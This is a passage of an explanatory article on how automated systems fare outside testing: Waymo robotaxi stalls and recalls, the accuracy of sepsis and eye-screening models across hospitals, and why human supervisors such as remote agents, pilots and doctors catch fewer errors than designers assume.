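Requests can become almost five times as frequent before anyone notices much. Beyond that point, the queue builds quickly. If each car suddenly starts sending a request every 10 minutes, about 250 cars are stopped after 10 minutes and 380 after half an hour. Such a threshold would fit Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon followed by a surge at 5 p.m.

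Fleet size matters just as much. With the same agents and the same blackout, a fleet of 400 cars would send 40 requests a minute, which the agents could just about handle. Each additional car would leave one more car stopped, so a fleet of 1,600 would have 1,200 cars stopped, each for half an hour. A precaution that works well for a small fleet can therefore block a city when the fleet grows, even if the cars and staff are as good as before. After the blackout, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation checks to match its current scale.

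The example is harsher than the real blackout, because its agents would release 2,400 cars an hour, each after a ten-minute wait, whereas Waymo logged 1,593 long stops in eleven hours. But the example doesn't account for cars obstructing each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that has its answer may still be stuck behind one that doesn't, so agents may need to prioritize certain requests rather than answer them in the order they arrive. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate when there are too many requests.

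In the example, the operator could clear most of the queue by doubling its agents, halving the requests or taking half the cars off the road. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. It has been less open about staffing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any given time. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, or roughly 36 per agent if all of them were on the road.

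### What should a car do when nobody answers?

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the Waymo stalls during the blackout an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. On this view, the driving software did more or less what it should, but the company had not prepared for so many requests at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, both argued that operators should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

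William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without human confirmation. The queue example supports him on traffic, since cars that send no requests cannot form a queue. But a car that wrongly enters a dark junction may hit someone. Whether Waymo should drop the check depends on how often an agent's answer prevents such a mistake, and neither its filing nor its blog post gives that number. Dropping the check would be reckless if agents overrule the car once in fifty requests, but if they do so only once in 100,000, the check achieves little and can delay ambulances.

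Smith questions whether stopping in traffic should count as a safe response. Under the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 system must be able to bring itself to a reasonably safe state, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. As with the fail-safe lift carrying a heart-attack patient, stopping the car is safe only if nobody urgently needs it to move.

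Accounts differ on why the cars stopped. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo blames slow answers from its agents, which fits better with the fact that the large majority of stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. A lost network would be a worse problem because hiring more agents would not help. An earthquake could easily cause both a network failure and slow answers.

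In its January filing, Waymo told the state commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address. But at the March hearing, Waymo manager Sam Cooper conceded that the company "did not perform well" during the outage, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. New rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 address part of the problem. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

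Better handling of dark traffic signals does not help with other disruptions. On 4 July 2026, crowds and unexpected road closures after San Francisco's fireworks trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, some for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events as well as emergencies.

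### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, entered a flooded road during intense rain, and the current pulled it in. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reported the next day that Waymo had paused its service in the city.

Waymo reported a software defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross, so it could still drive into the water. The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

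Waymo did not yet have a permanent remedy. As a temporary one, it updated its maps and "modified the scope of vehicle operations to increase weather-related constraints" (NHTSA letter, 2026), which narrowed the operational design domain.

Such a limit works only if someone knows in time that the weather has exceeded it. In Atlanta that May, a flood arrived before the official flash flood advisory, and several Waymo cars got stuck even though the new constraints were in place. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one of the newspaper's journalists got stuck three times on a single ride. Waymo told the newspaper that such advisories are only one of its inputs. The company did not answer when asked what its cars would do about a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

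Waymo paused service that month in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Before the storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, it monitored the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road. Nearly 59 millimetres of rain fell downtown that day, close to the average for all of November. The mayor said at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets, and Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that one passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved it remotely.

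Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early is safer than withdrawing cars from streets that are already flooding, but it also removes them from many streets that will stay dry. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a taxi service, as most riders can travel some other way. It would be harder to justify if a city relied on robotaxis to evacuate people.

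### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars began driving on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in California and Arizona. Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

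In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might move away from a fast-approaching lorry into a lane that workers had closed. Avoiding lorries is sensible, and better sensors would not correct the mistake if the car had already recognised the closed lane.

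Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, after the company made changes. Then three of them entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and in early November another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV prohibited Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, and it announced the order on 17 November. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the construction-zone incident had occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

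Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV had not claimed that anyone was hurt, only that the driving was a hazard. A car travelling at speed through a closed lane can kill a road worker, and the regulator could act before anyone was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. That is compatible with the order, because construction zones probably make up a small share of miles driven and could be dangerous without much effect on the average.

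The DMV will consider lifting the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Banning the cars only from construction zones would not have been enough, because road crews can close a lane on any freeway overnight and a car cannot avoid a construction zone it does not recognise. Freeways are on the car's map, so it can stay off them.

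## Why does a model that tests well perform differently in a hospital?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's records or images to estimate how likely the patient is to have an illness or to develop it soon. Its developers test it on data from a few hospitals and then supply it to many others, where conditions may differ from those in the tests. A new hospital's patients may be older or sicker. The model may also receive different data because the laboratory returns blood test results later or nurses photograph eyes in a darker room. Staff may respond differently to alerts, for example because they have already seen too many false ones.

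### How often is an alarm right?

A test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom it raises an alarm, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it does not. A nurse who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is that this patient is ill. That depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all tested patients who have the illness.

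Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients. If 20% of them are ill, the test raises an alarm for 1,800 of the 2,000 ill patients and for 400 of the 8,000 healthy ones. So 1,800 of its 2,200 alarms are right, or 82%. The same test does much worse where the illness is rare:

| Patients who are ill | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
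|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)), where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the base rate.

A developer who tests a model on very ill patients and a hospital that runs it on everyone it admits may therefore be in different rows of the table, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Greater sensitivity hardly helps, because at a base rate of 1% and a specificity of 95%, even a test that caught every ill patient would be right in only 17% of its alarms. To make 82% of alarms correct again, the developer would have to raise the specificity to about 99.8%, which means cutting false alarms to one twenty-fifth of their number.

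In the top row, a nurse who hurries to the bedside finds an ill patient four times out of five. In the bottom row, the nurse finds one only about once in six or seven times. Most nurses will eventually start finishing their current task before responding. If they ignore half of the alarms, whether true or false, they respond to alarms for only 45 of the 100 ill patients, although the test's sensitivity is still 90%.

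*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier alert that produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The team behind its replacement chose a stricter alarm threshold to avoid tiring the staff again, and accepted that the new alert caught 76% of cases instead of the target of 80%.

### The Epic sepsis model

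Sepsis is a life-threatening disorder in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

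*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

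The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18%, and 843 of them, about 12%, had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught. In the rest, the alert gave doctors little information they had not already acted on.

The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. (The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so even a model with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms.)

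Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes. He considers that definition too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. A model can predict billing codes well but be poor at alerting a nurse when a patient is becoming septic.

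A later comparison of hospitals, which the University of Michigan summarised in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model also did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One likely reason is that such patients often have abnormal blood tests and a fast pulse even without sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it.

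The model also depended on what doctors had already done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and the first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because the doctor was already worried. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reported that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. A test on old records can easily miss this problem because the records include the doctor's orders. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

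In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The model may have become less accurate because it had not been trained on patients with the new disease. But even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a ward is overwhelmed, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

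### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025 about 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

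| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The required score varied too much for hospitals to copy each other's settings. Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14.

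The base rate explains only some of the differences. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alarms were correct there than at Michigan, because the model raised far fewer false ones. The researchers think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, where patients have more complex conditions and stay longer.

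Laboratory routines also mattered. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored the model's scores from that hour for patients without one. This excluded patients who became septic in that hour, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If these patients are counted as missed, Michigan's 60% falls to about 42%. This count is harsh because no model can give much warning of sepsis that appears within an hour of arrival. But a hospital that bought the system expecting it to cover everyone in the emergency department would first have to speed up its blood tests.

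The share of correct alarms in the table also makes the model look better than it is, because it counts each patient once and treats an alarm as correct however long before the sepsis it comes. By that count, staff deal with about four to eight alarms for each real case. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse needs to know whether sepsis is near. To catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms. Silencing repeat alarms for, say, eight hours after the first greatly reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found much the same elsewhere, with an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for each true one.

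This evidence does not show whether the new version saves lives, because Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. They found that the model's correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which leaves time to act. But the warnings can help only if someone believes them, and at least three out of four alerts are wrong.

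### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results typically took one to two weeks. Google had built a system that could assess a photograph in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

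Beede's team at Google visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the system and interview them, while other researchers measured its accuracy. When the system worked well, nurses could refer a patient to a specialist immediately. But it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and made it reject any below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

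Refusing a blurred image is sensible because a guess could miss a disease that blinds people, but patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Like Waymo's confirmation checks, the precaution passed work to a few people who were already busy. Slow internet connections added delay because the system had to upload every image. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

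A test that measures accuracy only on usable photographs would miss all of this. The problem also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that in an American screening programme 42.5% of photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics.

During the study, Google's researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This required no change to the model, and Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that it reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work.

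Use of the system has since spread. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme and found it 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the study does not show how the system would perform without them. In October 2024 Google licensed it to three companies, which aim to carry out 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, including about a million in Thailand, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*.

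*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports how the system performed in ordinary use, after more than 600,000 screenings in India. American eye specialists graded a random sample of photographs from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. For severe disease, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%, both better than in the invented test above. But because only 3.7% of patients had severe disease, the system was right in 50.7% of the cases it graded as severe.

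Such false alarms are easier to tolerate than false sepsis alerts. They send a patient for an eye examination, but nobody has to leave another patient's bedside. The designers also limited the harm from the system's misses by having it refer moderate cases as well as severe ones. It graded four severe cases as only moderate, but still referred every patient in the sample with severe disease to a specialist.

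These results call for some caution. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and they excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably the hardest. The sample also had fewer than 150 severe cases, so a true miss rate of 1% could easily have produced no misses. The system still could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, compared with 13.1% for the specialists. At the system's rate, about 1.25 million of 6 million people screened would need to be examined again.

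### Checking a model after release

Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large study of how any approved AI device for eye disease performed after release. It came about seven years after the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first such device, IDx-DR, in 2018. After a device is released, cameras and the mix of patients change, and a software update meant to improve the model can make it worse. The researchers recommend that every company monitor its device and publish the results, although they admit that this is costly.

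One good trial is not enough to show how a system will perform on other patients. In a large trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. When *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* tested it on different patients, its sensitivity was 95.9%, but its specificity was only 68.5%. The share of patients without the disease who received false alarms was about 31%, up from 9% in the first trial. A clinic that had planned its specialist appointments around the first trial would have needed far more of them.

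Monitoring is harder when a model influences the outcome it predicts. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as septic partly based on orders for antibiotics and cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to be counted as septic and the alert as correct. An alert can also be counted as false because a doctor responded early and prevented the organ damage that defines sepsis. The researchers found no change in the sepsis rate after the new model came into use, which suggests that the alerts added few cases, but they note that the problem has no standard solution.

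Hospitals can avoid this problem by running a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. This works best before a hospital starts using the model. The four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they could not switch the alerts off to compare the two versions fairly.

Local adjustment seems to help, though it is hard to say how much. Every site in the 2026 sepsis study had adjusted the new model to its own patients, but Epic had also redesigned the model, so the improvement could have come from either change. Sometimes changing the clinic is more useful than adjusting the model. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an eye-screening programme in Northern California that used targeted measures to raise the share of usable photographs in its second year. With better photographs,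 fewer patients are left without a result, even if the model is no more accurate.

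## Does a human supervisor remove the remaining risk?

A human supervisor usually reduces the remaining risk, but often by less than the designers assume. Many organisations treat supervision as the last layer of protection. A nurse confirms the dose, a remote agent tells a robotaxi what it is looking at, and a pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects. Each supervisor has to notice a rare error in time and still know what to do about it. Supervisors can also be wrong, as when a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus.

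### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over the routine control. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which includes the rare and difficult cases, and also has to watch the machine.
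2. People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour.
3. Skills fade without use. An operator who once adjusted the plant smoothly may now overcorrect, and knowledge that people seldom use becomes hard to recall.
4. Someone who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency nobody has that half hour.
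5. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the work then requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process.

Alarms help with the second problem, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, even an attentive operator cannot check those decisions by making them again, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

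These problems may take a generation to appear, because the first supervisors of an automated plant learned to run it by hand and their successors did not. The plant can therefore perform well for years thanks to skills that nobody there is learning any more.

Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most investment in training. She did not want companies to return to manual control. Her paper is mostly reasoning, supported by other people's small studies, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in any particular job. A ward nurse also has more to keep her alert than someone watching a dial.

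### Automation complacency and the Tempe crash

Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising a system checks it less because it is nearly always right. Suppose a supervisor checks 200 cases a day from a system that makes one error in 10,000. On average, an error appears once every 50 working days, and the supervisor finds nothing in between. A person who has found nothing in thousands of checks has some reason to attend to other things, so complacency is not necessarily a moral failing, although the word suggests one.

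On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

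| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
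| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the design relied on the operator but did not alert her.

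The operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

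The operator chose to watch a show even though Uber's rules prohibited phone use. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency, and it cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while competitors such as GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).

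Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre that repeated the scenario on a closed track found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

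When Uber resumed testing, it kept the Volvo braking active and put two operators in each car. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that alerted operators when they looked away for several seconds.

### Air France 447

Attentive supervisors can fail too. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

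The aircraft measured its speed through small tubes called Pitot probes. At 2:10:05 a.m., the readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

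The copilot at the controls made large movements to level the wings and pulled the nose up. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, noticed that the aircraft was climbing, and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall with its nose still up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. The speed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

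Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what was coming. In the previous six months, the more experienced copilot had flown 204 hours but made only nine landings.

They also lacked the information they needed. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning was even more confusing, because it stopped below 60 knots, when the software treated the sensor readings as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

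The BEA found some of the same mistakes on earlier flights that had lost their speed readings. Crews tended not to apply the emergency procedure and often thought the stall warning was false. Those crews kept control of their aircraft, however, so the outcome here also depended on how this crew flew.

The BEA concluded that the industry's safety model relied on pilots to steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. A crew that has lost all understanding of the situation may be unable to do either, which the BEA called a "common failure mode". The same kind of failure stopped both navigation units on Ariane 5.

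### Doctors who work with AI

Recent studies have looked for the same effects in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres as they looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

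Before the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed roughly one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found an adenoma. The groups may have differed, because the study was observational rather than randomised. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so some of the drop could reflect habit, such as waiting for the tool to mark a growth.

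Lost skill matters mainly when the tool is unavailable or when the hospital relies on the doctor to find what the tool has missed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of how well doctors resist wrong advice. The researchers gave six written cases, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

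The average covers all six cases, so if the advice did no harm in the three cases where it was correct, the loss in the other three was about twice the average. The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. Half of the advice was wrong, so the doctors had far more reason to be suspicious of it than of a good system's advice. If errors had been rarer, they might have checked even less.

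### How much does a supervisor add?

Suppose a system makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 cases, and a supervisor catches 95% of the errors. The other 5% get through, so the combined error rate is 1 in 200,000. This assumes that the supervisor is as good at catching errors in cases that are hard for the system as in any others.

That is often not true. If someone enters a patient's weight wrongly in the hospital record, the dose calculator uses the wrong weight, and the nurse then checks the dose against the same record. If half of the system's errors are like this and the supervisor catches only 20% of them, the share of all errors that get through is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 42.5%. The combined error rate is then about 1 in 23,500, more than eight times the first estimate.

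| Errors in which both see the same misleading evidence | Errors caught | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 25% | 76% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 1 in 23,500 |
| All | 20% | 1 in 12,500 |

A supervisor who tried harder would reduce the risk only slightly. Even if the supervisor caught every error in the half with good evidence, the combined rate would improve only from 1 in 23,500 to 1 in 25,000. A second supervisor who looks at the same record and is misled in the same cases would help about as little. But if the nurse weighed the patient, and this reduced the share of errors with misleading evidence from half to a tenth, the rate would fall to 1 in 80,000.

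A hospital could easily overestimate its supervisors. If it tests them with obvious errors, it will measure 95% and calculate 1 in 200,000.

Supervisors can also introduce errors. The system is right in 9,999 of 10,000 cases, so a supervisor who wrongly changes one in a thousand correct outputs adds about ten errors while trying to catch one. Whether this matters depends on the harm the added errors cause. Stopping a car unnecessarily on an empty street is a minor error, but withholding a drug that a patient needs may be a serious one.

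### When operators save the system

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of operators because investigators study the cases where they failed. When a nurse notices and corrects a strange dose, there is usually no accident to investigate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their training programmes, procedures or designs would work without it.

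On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later said he had been far from certain, but he had evidence that did not come from the satellites.

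On 4 November 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The pilots faced a far longer list of faults than the crew of Air France 447, but there happened to be five of them in the cockpit, which helped. They kept the aircraft steady, spent about 50 minutes working through the fault messages, and landed with all 469 people unhurt.

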